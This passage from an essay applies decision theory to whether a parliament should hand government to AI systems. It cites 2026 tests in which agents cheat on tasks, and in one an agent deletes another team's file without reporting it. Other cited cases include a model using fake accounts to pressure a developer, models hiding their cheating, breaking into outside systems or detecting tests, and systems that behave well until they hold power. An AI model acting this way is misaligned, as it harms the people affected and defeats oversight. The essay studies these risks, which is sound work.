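60h − 40f.

If good systems always pass and the two periods are equal, waiting beats delegating now as long as the tests catch more than half of the bad systems. But if bad systems can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, so that 95% of them pass, waiting is worth only 60 − 38 = 22, hardly more than waiting without tests.

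The parliament could commission several inquiries. If five inquiries are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which is enough. If a bad system fools all five in the same way, the parliament learns little more from five than from one.

### What did the tests of 2026 show?

One relevant kind of evidence is how often AI agents cheat to complete a task, which is called reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing results from a test of this in early December 2026, as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray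 Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
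| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A parliament could learn from such a test, because the models differ greatly and a country that chose its AI government without one might have picked one of the bottom two. But the margins are wide, with Faisal giving a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan, which funds its own public tests, sells private ones to AI developers. Even if the best rate carried over to governing, systems that made 10,000 decisions a year would cheat on about 80 of them.

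These percentages don't measure the accuracy a. Estimating a would require knowing how often systems that do well on such tests go on to govern badly, and no system has governed. The tests also cover ordinary tasks, so a system that would cheat only when a great deal was at stake could do as well on them as one that would never cheat.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they detected the test. The improvement is good news about the models if training explains it,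 but if they detected the test, a bad system would have produced the same result, and f is high.

Asking AI systems how they would rule isn't enough to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks the same institute gave them, and that most did not admit it when asked.

**Would reassuring evidence hold up after delegation?** In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from "very low" in February. The report claims that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Anthropic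 gives four arguments for this, each headed with a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, as the five inquiries do, provided that they don't all fail together. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. That could weaken two of the four arguments, the one based on experience with earlier models and the one based on its alignment assessment.

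METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but required no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models couldn't yet do very much, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

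Their reason for agreeing, that weak models may be safe because they are weak, is of little use to the parliament. Any system able to run a foreign policy would be strong enough to do harm, so the parliament would need the kind of evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found missing.

Some of the evidence about AI rule may be impossible to get without living under it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point. The team judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting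 evidence has serious gaps, not that the danger is unlikely. They suspect that nobody could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties. For example, it would be reckless to give a system real command of an army to see whether it would give up that command. If they are right, the accuracy *a* has a limit that the parliament can't raise by waiting longer.

Uuk and colleagues also leave out the parliament's case, in which people lose control because they delegate decisions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to do well on them.

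An AI government would consist of many systems passing work to one another, and systems can behave differently together than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those that saw it cheated too, and 34% still did if an AI reviewer had rejected it. When later given a fresh problem with nothing to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

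The agents were working on set problems, and ministries might have better controls. Even so, a parliament that tested AI candidates one at a time could judge each one accurately and still be wrong about the government they would form together.

Waiting can reveal how AI systems behave, but the information can take months to arrive. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which that search had missed. The company found the missing transcripts only in August, seven months after the incident, while preparing records that METR, an outside group, had requested. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing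 else as serious.

The evidence may also exist without reaching the public. Anthropic gave METR a large amount of private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A parliament could pass a law to see such evidence, but its voters would have to take the conclusion on trust. Results also go out of date, so by the time a parliament has finished studying one generation of models, it may be voting on another. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

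This evidence is better at exposing bad systems than at establishing that a system is good. A high cheating rate or a break-in is hard to explain away, but a system could have a clean record for several reasons. In the example's terms, f is probably high, but nobody knows whether it is above one half, so if the two periods were equally long, the parliament couldn't be sure that waiting for tests was worthwhile. If the second period were nine times as long as the first, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the tests passed every good system and caught at least about 6% of the bad ones. Today's tests probably catch that many, so the case for waiting depends more on how long AI rule would last than on how good the tests are.

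### What if nobody has thought of it?

All of these calculations assume that the parliament has a complete list of what could happen. Unawareness differs from uncertainty because a member who thinks the AI systems might be dishonest can give that a probability, but she can't give one to a possibility that has never occurred to her. For example, a parliament that had only thought about models one at a time might have missed Vaid's result.

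Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outcome that nobody in the parliament has considered. Each system is honest alone, but together they govern disastrously, at −600 a period. The chances of the good and bad outcomes it does know about shrink to 54% and 36%. The parliament waits for a test that detects ordinary bad AI rule perfectly, and believes that this plan is worth 60. But systems with the unknown fault pass the test, so the plan is really worth

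0.54 × 100 + 0.10 × (−600) = −6.

Delegating now would be worse, at −84. If somebody thinks of the fault before the vote but the parliament can't test for it, the parliament should refuse to delegate, and gets 0. If it can also test for the fault, it gets 54. Thinking of the fault is therefore worth 6, and being able to test for it is worth another 54.

The economist John Quiggin studied how such a total divides. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, starts with someone who faces two equally likely states of the world and must decide how to prepare. If she puts everything into one state, she gets M when it occurs and nothing when the other does. If she prepares equally for both, she gets B either way. Depending on what she knows, she can expect:

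- M/2 if she has thought of only one state, because she prepares for that one and it occurs half the time;
- B if she has thought of both but doesn't know which will occur;
- M if she knows which will occur.

The value of awareness is the first improvement, B − M/2, and the value of information is the second, M − B. B cancels when they are added, so they always total M/2. If M is 100 and B is 70, awareness is worth 20 and information 30. If B is 50, awareness is worth nothing and information 50, and if B is 100, awareness is worth 50 and information nothing.

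Quiggin proves the same for any number of states. If state s has probability p and is worth at most M to someone prepared for it, the values of awareness and information add up to the sum of p × (1 − p) × M over all the states. He assumes that a person with the narrowest view has thought of just one state, and that the chance that it is state s is also p. With ten equally likely states worth 100 each, the total is 90, compared with 50 for two. So the more states there are, the more there is to gain from awareness and information together.

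The split between the two depends on how well one precaution works across several states. If safeguards against dishonest systems and safeguards against unstable ones compete for the same money, a parliament that prepares for both will do neither well. B is then low, and a parliament that waits should spend the time finding out which danger is real. If one safeguard works against both, B is high, and the important thing is to have thought of the second danger at all, because covering it costs little.

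A country that keeps human government doesn't need to know the list, because it gets 0 in the example whether AI rule would have been good, dishonest or disastrous in some way no one imagined. Quiggin describes a similar case, in which someone who can't tell two states apart considers only plans with the same result in both. If the states are equally likely and offer the same opportunities, she chooses B anyway, and awareness adds nothing. The comparison is limited because human government can also go wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

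The parliament can't include in its calculations an outcome nobody has imagined, but it can expect that some exist and plan for them. It could ask for a bigger margin than the known risks require, and pay people to look for new kinds of failure as well as measure the old ones. Gray Swan does this on a small scale. Since September 2024 it has held 19 public competitions, with more than $1 million in prizes, in which people try to break AI models. It uses the attacks they find in its own tests.

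Waiting gives people time to think of possibilities they hadn't considered, which makes it worth more than the 40 of quasi-option value, though nobody can say how much more. Somebody may think of a benefit of AI rule that no one had noticed, or of a form of government better than either option. People can use such a discovery, good or bad, only if the choice is still open by then. After an irrevocable step, it would be up to the AI systems to act on it.

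No test can show that a parliament has thought of everything, so a nervous one could use this argument to wait forever. It might do better to track how often new kinds of failure appear. If AI systems had done much of a country's work for ten years and nobody had seen a new kind of failure in the last five, the list of known failures would probably be close to complete for that sort of work. It could still lack failures that appear only once the systems are in charge. A system that would abuse power might have no reason to reveal this before it had any. People could then learn whether it was honest, as well as what life under AI rule was like, only by living under it.

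## What is the discovery worth if there is no way back?

If the parliament delegates irrevocably, the country will probably find out eventually whether AI rule is good, but there will be no later vote in which to use the answer. Suppose everyone learns the truth at the end of the first period. The second period is still worth −100 if AI rule is bad and 100 if it is good, so delegating now is worth 40 whether or not anyone learns the truth.

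Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, make this point about land. Once someone has developed all of it, anything she learns later "has no economic value". They write the quasi-option value as a difference between two values of information, one for a decider who has waited and one for a decider who has already acted. For the parliament that is

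(60 − 20) − (40 − 40) = 40.

The second bracket is zero after any fully irreversible step, however much people learn from it.

Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argues that news is worth less to people in an inflexible position. The harder the position is to leave, the less willing they are to act on what they learn. He counts a position as perfectly irreversible if nothing the decision-maker can do would change what happens next. By this definition, AI rule could be perfectly irreversible and still improve or deteriorate enormously over a century, as long as people couldn't steer it.

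An irrevocable step doesn't reduce R, the value of discovering what AI rule is like, because R never depended on using the discovery. But people who say they are curious usually also have some use in mind. The parliament has to leave such uses out when it estimates R for an irrevocable step, and the result may be smaller than people expect, since they rarely have to ask themselves how much they want knowledge they could never act on. The closest everyday case may be a patient who wants to know whether she has an incurable disease. Some patients do want to know, but many of them would use the answer to settle their affairs.

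### Who could still use the answer?

An irreversible step can inform other decisions. A woman can't undo having a first child, but what she learns helps her decide whether to have a second. Similarly, a citizen who hated life under AI rule might emigrate, if there were somewhere to go, and one who liked it might have a larger family. But delegation would take away the largest decisions, where knowing about AI rule would help most.

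Other countries could gain more. Suppose that two countries face the parliament's choice, and that nobody can learn the truth about AI rule until some country lives under it. If both delegate now, each expects 40. If one delegates while its neighbour waits to see the result, the neighbour can then follow or refuse, and expects 60. The first country's decision is therefore worth 20 to the neighbour, and 20 to every other country in the same position. If ten countries are watching, their expected gain is 200 in total, five times what the first country expects for itself.

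Each country would rather watch than go first, since watching is worth 60 and going first is worth 40. If they all hold back, each expects only 20. Attanasi and Montesano mention a related result from their earlier work on two decision-makers who affect each other. In that work, the chance to learn by developing can benefit even the one who develops nothing, presumably because the other's development informs both.

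Letting neighbouring countries learn from the result is a respectable reason for a country to go first, but it has limits. The neighbours could count the pioneer's wars and compare its incomes, yet on Paul's view they still wouldn't know what living there was like. The pioneer's citizens might also praise AI rule as the vampires in Paul's example praise being vampires. And the pioneer's AI government might not leave its neighbours free to refuse. Even without these problems, the pioneer's parliament would be exposing its own citizens to a 40% chance of permanent bad government partly so that foreigners could learn from it. The neighbours could learn much the same from a trial the pioneer could end, so their interest in the result is hardly a reason to make the step permanent.

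### When acting is the way to learn

The economists' case for waiting assumed that information becomes available whether or not anyone acts. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, considered the case where people can learn the effects of development only by developing something. Development then has a quasi-option value of its own. The economists Miller and Lad made the same point independently that year.

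Suppose the country is divided into 100 equal provinces, and irrevocably handing one of them to AI systems is the only way to learn the truth about AI rule for the others. The province handed over is worth 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. The other 99 can wait a period and then choose with full information, which is worth 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, for a total of 59.8. Handing over the whole country at once is worth 40, and waiting without handing over any province is worth 20, because the parliament learns nothing.

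So Freeman's argument can justify an irrevocable step, but only one that leaves the decision about most of the country open. In his model, any amount of development brings full information. According to Attanasi and Montesano, the best choice is then to develop either everything now or the smallest possible amount. When full development is better, that is because of its expected benefits, and the information adds nothing to the case for it.

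In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, a reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) rejected his claim that the original quasi-option value can be negative. They said he had confused it with the net advantage of preserving the land. With an 80% chance of good AI rule, for example, the parliament loses by waiting even though its quasi-option value is positive.

Fisher and Hanemann accepted his other argument, that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing, and thought it needed no algebra. How much this matters in practice, they wrote, depends on whether people can in fact get the information only by developing, and on how much they have to develop to get it. Off the coast of California, an oil company finds out whether there is oil by drilling exploratory wells, which is already a kind of development. But when the question is what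 a wild area is worth if left alone, biologists can study its plants without anyone clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann believed that the relevant cases were often of this second kind.

It seems that people can learn some things about AI rule without trying it, but other things only by trying it. Researchers can test AI systems for dishonesty without letting them govern a country. But to find out how people would like being governed by these systems, or how the systems would behave once they held real power, somebody has to put them in power.

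It is harder to say how much the parliament would have to delegate to learn what it wants to know. Handing over one province might be enough to show whether residents miss having elections. But it might show nothing about a system with hidden aims, which could govern that province well and wait until it had the rest. In that case the parliament would learn the truth only after it had handed over every province, and Freeman's argument would give it no reason to start.

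### How much should the parliament hand over to find out?

Attanasi and Montesano study cases between these extremes. The deeper a company drills, the more likely it is to find out whether there is oil, while felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. In their model, the chance of learning in time rises with the amount developed, and news may also arrive by itself. They call the gain from news that arrives by itself the *waiting value*. The *testing value* is the further gain from also being able to learn by developing.

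We can apply this to the parliament, with every handover still irrevocable. Suppose there is no inquiry, and the chance of learning the truth by the end of the first period equals the share of the country handed over. If the parliament hands over half, that half is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20. For the other half, an informed choice and an uninformed one are equally likely. For a whole country these are worth 60 and 20, which average 40, so the other half is also worth 20 and the total is 40. The last column of the table adds an inquiry that has an even chance of finding the truth without any handover, so the chance of learning the truth rises from one half with no handover to certainty with a full one.

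| Share handed over now | No inquiry | With an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| One quarter | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| One half | 40 | 45 |
| Three quarters | 42.5 | 43.75 |
| All | 40 | 40 |

A parliament that could never learn anything would hand over the whole country, since delegating now is worth 40 and delegating later 20. If it can learn from a partial handover, it does best to hand over three quarters and keep the rest until it knows more. With the inquiry, it does best to hand over half. Attanasi and Montesano find the same pattern for land and call it surprising. The chance to learn by developing sometimes encourages development, as one might expect, but it can also reduce it, because a decider who would otherwise have cleared the whole forest may clear part of it and look at the result.

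With the inquiry in place, the testing value is 45 − 40 = 5, because the inquiry alone would leave the parliament with 40 whatever it handed over. They also conclude that testing value always rises with the chance that news arrives by itself, but that doesn't hold for the parliament or under their own formulas. Suppose a full handover adds 40 percentage points to the chance of learning. Testing is then worth 1 if the inquiry has a 30% chance of success and 4 if it has a 50% chance, but only 2.25 at 60%, because a good enough inquiry makes testing less necessary.

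### How large would R have to be?

None of these figures includes the wish to discover. Go back to the choice between delegating the whole country now and waiting for an inquiry that is certain to find the truth. A parliament that delegates now makes the discovery for certain, so delegating is worth

40 + R.

A parliament that waits will delegate only if it learns that AI rule is good, which has a probability of 0.6. In that case people still find out what AI rule is like, one period later. Waiting is worth

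60 + 0.6R.

Delegating now is better if 40 + R is more than 60 + 0.6R. That means 0.4R must be more than 20, so R must be more than 50. When the parliament was comparing delegation with refusing for good, R only had to be more than 10. The threshold is much higher now because waiting usually only postpones the discovery.

It also matters *which* discovery has to be worth 50. Whether the parliament delegates now or waits, people have a 60% chance of finding out what good AI rule is like, so that part of R cancels. Delegating early gains 100 if AI rule is good and loses 200 if it is bad:

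0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

Only the discovery of what *bad* AI rule is like can make up this shortfall of 20. The country has a 40% chance of making that discovery, so it would have to be worth more than 50 to people who had just lost 200 by making it and couldn't end AI rule.

If a parliament can wait for evidence, the case for discovery therefore depends entirely on Paul's view that finding out a life is bad can still be valuable. Few citizens would be glad to have found out what permanent misrule is like.

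The threshold of 50 changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | R must be more than |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 50 |
| AI rule has an even chance of being good | 100 |
| AI rule has a 65% chance of being good | about 14 |
| The inquiry is right 90% of the time | about 24 |
| A discovery made one period late counts for half | about 29 |
| The second period is nine times as long as the first | 850 |

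Impatience strengthens the case for delegating now. If the people who want to find out would all be dead by the second period, a late discovery would be worth nothing to them, and R would only need to exceed 20. The length of the future matters far more than impatience. In the last row, bad AI rule lasts ten periods instead of two, but people discover what it is like only once, since their descendants grow up under it and discover very little.

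### A trial that people can end

The parliament could also delegate for one period and then vote again. Assume for now that people really could take control back at the end, at no cost. Assume too that one period of living under AI rule shows whether it is good. The first period is worth 20 on average, as before. In the second, people keep AI rule if it has been good and end it if it has been bad, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. They find out what AI rule is like in either case, so the trial is worth

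20 + 60 + R = 80 + R.

| Plan | Value | If R is 0 | If R is 50 | If R is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate irrevocably now | 40 + R | 40 | 90 | 140 |
| Wait for the truth, then decide | 60 + 0.6R | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Run a trial, then decide | 80 + R | 80 | 130 | 180 |

The trial is worth 40 more than irrevocable delegation, whatever R is. The two plans are identical in the first period, so they bring the same discovery. They differ only if AI rule is bad, which has a probability of 0.4. In that case the trial saves the country 100 in the second period, so its expected advantage is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Greater curiosity therefore gives parliament more reason to try AI rule, but not to make it permanent.

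The trial also beats waiting, even for a parliament with no curiosity. That result depends on the loss from a bad first period being limited to 100. If bad AI rule could do lasting damage, such as by starting a nuclear war, ending the trial wouldn't undo it, and waiting might be better.

People already use trials for big personal decisions. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes "testing the waters", or taking small, reversible steps before a full commitment. Adrian Camilleri, who has asked more than 600 people about their biggest decisions, recommends something similar in *Making a big life-changing decision* (2026), an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney. Someone can take a secondment before changing careers, or spend a month in a city before moving there. He also advises people to choose in advance the dates or warning signs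 that will make them reconsider. A parliament could write these into the law that began the trial, so that AI rule would end on a fixed date unless people voted to renew it.

### Does permanence change what people discover?

The result that a trial is the better plan at every R assumes that both plans reveal the same thing. Camilleri admits that a trial can't fully rehearse a big choice, and one of his examples is that "living together isn't marriage". A couple who live together find out whether they can share a kitchen and a bank account, but they may not find out what it is like to have promised to stay.

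Ullmann-Margalit (2006) argues in *Big Decisions* that ordinary decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but may not suit very small or very large ones. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) explains Ullmann-Margalit's term for one kind of large decision, "opting". Someone opts if her choice will transform her, she can't reverse it, she knows both of these things when she chooses, and the option she turned down "casts a lingering shadow". Ullmann-Margalit also discusses a "small-step strategy", and a person who can go back after each step is not opting.

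By this definition, a country that runs a revocable trial isn't opting either. Its citizens would live under AI rule knowing that they could return to human government, and might think of themselves as visitors. Citizens who had delegated for good would know they couldn't return, and some might mourn human government or feel relieved that the argument was over. The parliament can't learn from any trial what it is like to live under AI rule with no way back.

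Marriage supports this objection less clearly than it seems to. *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse* distinguishes marriage from other intimate relationships partly because people assume that it is permanent. But most married people can legally divorce, and to many of them marriage still feels different from living together. Much of the difference must therefore come from intending to stay rather than from being unable to leave. A country could likewise hand over its government, intending the handover to be permanent, and still keep a legal way out.

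Some people do want leaving to be harder. Yefet (2026), in *I Do Not to Un-Do*, examines covenant marriage, an optional form of marriage in some American states that severely restricts divorce. Couples who choose it presumably hope it will strengthen their marriage. It would be odd to choose it mainly to find out what being unable to leave is like, but the parliament would need that motive here.

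Suppose the parliament does have that motive. Let k be the share of the discovery that a trial would bring. The trial is then worth 80 + kR, and irrevocable delegation is better if (1 − k)R is more than 40. If a trial would reveal half of what permanent AI rule would, R has to be more than 80.

But couples often live together and then marry, and a parliament could do the same. It could run the trial and make AI rule permanent only if the trial went well. People would get the first part of the discovery for certain and the rest with a probability of 0.6, so this plan is worth

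80 + kR + 0.6 × (1 − k)R.

Delegating irrevocably from the start is better only if (1 − k)R is more than 100. R has to be more than 200 if k is one half, and more than 100 even if k is zero because a trial would reveal nothing about permanent AI rule. As before, the extra discovery is what it is like to be permanently stuck with *bad* AI rule. Permanence may well change what people find out, but a parliament that wants to know what permanence is like can nearly always try AI rule first.

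A more serious problem is that a badly motivated AI system has a reason to behave well until the trial ends. The parliament's mistake would then be to take a good first period as proof of good motives and give the system permanent power. This is a reason to keep renewing the trial for as long as people can still end it, rather than follow a good trial with a permanent handover.

### Albania's AI minister

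Albania has already given an AI system a government post, at least in name. Diella began as a chatbot at the country's National Agency for Information Society, built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Albania later gave it the rank of minister. Its task was to fight corruption in public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to private firms.

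A year later, the agency that built Diella was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). If the suspicion is correct, the people who were supposed to remove human corruption from the process were taking part in it. That would be worth knowing, but it would tell us about people rather than about AI.

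There is little sign that Diella has been governing. People set the procurement policy, and Diella helped to announce it. Delina Ibrahimaj, the human minister for the economy and innovation, said that the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, as the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports. In November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that the prime minister, Edi Rama, has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

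The vizier test is to find whose thinking best predicts what the government will do, and in Albania that is still Rama's. Albanians have learned what it is like to have an AI system with a minister's title, but almost nothing about what it is like for one to decide who gets a contract, and nothing about how it would behave if nobody could overrule it. In the example's terms, k is close to zero, and so is the chance that this trial would expose a bad system.

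Albania could learn more by letting the system award some contracts itself for a fixed term, with auditors checking a sample afterwards. It would learn still more by letting the system set a ministry's budget. At each step, officials would get less practice doing the work, and more people would have an interest in keeping the system in place. The trials that reveal most about AI rule are therefore likely to be the hardest to end.

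## Would people be able and willing to take control back?

A trial of AI rule is worth 80 + R only if people are certain to end it when it goes badly. The law can give them the right to end it, but that right has value only to the extent that they would use it. Let e, the exercise probability, be the chance that people could and would take control back if AI rule proved bad.

As before, the first period is worth 20 on average, and good AI rule brings 100 in the second. But bad AI rule now ends only with probability e, and otherwise costs another 100. The trial is therefore worth

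20 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − e) × 100 + R = 40 + 40e + R.

If e is 1, this is 80 + R. If e is 0, it is 40 + R, the same as irrevocable delegation, even if by law AI rule lapses next spring unless parliament renews it.

People might leave bad AI rule in place because they couldn't end it or because they didn't want to. If q is the chance that they could take control back, and w is the chance that they would want to, given that they could, then e = q × w. If q is 0.7 and w is 0.6, e is 0.42. With R at 0, the trial is then worth 40 + 16.8 = 56.8, which is less than the 60 from waiting for an inquiry that finds the truth. With R at 10, the trial is worth 66.8, and waiting rises to 66 because a parliament that waits will probably make the discovery later anyway.

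| q | w | e | Trial if R is 0 | R needed for the trial to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 72.4 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 59.6 | more than 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 56.8 | more than 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 | more than 25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 40 | more than 50 |

A parliament could think that people would probably be able to take control back, and would probably want to, and still put the chance that they would do it below one half. How much this matters depends on the alternative. Waiting without learning anything is worth only 20, and on these figures even a trial that nobody could end is worth more.

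### Would people still know how to govern?

Governing is a skill, and people lose skills they stop using. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, gives one account of how this happens to doctors. Once automated systems take over a task, doctors have fewer chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they have learned. Their work shifts from doing the task to supervising it.

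Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen, on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the effect remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

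That is a large drop in a few months, but AI may not be the whole cause. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors might miss more growths with or without AI. Even when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is lower than the rate before they had it. A loss of unaided skill alone wouldn't easily explain that, though the difference could be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and notes that seasonal variation or a change in the kind of patients could also explain the drop.

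A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. But after adjustment for differences between patients, their first and last rates were about the same.

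Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days but not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill may therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian result is less certain for the less experienced doctors, one of whom did only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. These doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

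This is fairly reassuring about a short trial of AI rule, but not about a long one. In both countries the doctors still handled the instrument and made the decisions, while the AI only marked places to look. But under AI rule, people would no longer make the main decisions. Even a temporary loss of skill could be dangerous in the first months after people took back control, and someone who had grown up under AI rule would have no earlier skill to recover.

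People who rely on AI may also give up more easily when they have to work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, these people solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while a group that never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was partly unfair, because people who were bad at fractions could pass the screening by copying the assistant's answers. A second experiment screened everyone with a test before the assistant appeared, and the gap in problems solved narrowed to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been chance.

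These are modest effects on an unimportant task, but they appeared after about 15 minutes. If they carry over to politics, they would lower both q and w. For example, a parliament that took back its powers and struggled with its first budget might soon ask the AI systems to write it.

### Would anyone have to obey?

People may no longer have the power to take control back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments look after their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising his soldiers too much, since they can refuse orders or stand aside while somebody else overthrows him. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. They depend less on taxpayers, who then take less part in politics, and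 they can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

AI could end the state's need for its people's work and cooperation. If AI systems did most of the work, the state could live on taxes from AI companies and police protests without human officers. Strikes and mass resignations would lose their force. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because companies and governments that replace people with AI gain an advantage over those that don't, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

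Efforts to protect people can make them more dependent. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income out of the profits. Citizens no longer go hungry, but they have less economic power over the state, which now controls their income.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic institutions might survive in form. Politicians would still pass laws, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. An oversight board might need other AI systems to understand what it was overseeing. In such a country, the right to end AI rule could remain in law for a century, but members of parliament might have to ask the AI systems to draft the repeal and carry it out.

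People could easily overestimate how much ability they had left. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their performance with help were too high. Similarly, a ministry whose staff approved excellent AI drafts every week would appear able to write them without AI.

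Gradual disempowerment is a forecast about institutions that don't yet exist, and people may have more time than it suggests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed human engineers and soldiers, people would keep much of their power to refuse. A parliament could also protect q by leaving the army, the police and the power stations in human hands throughout the trial.

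### Would people want to go back?

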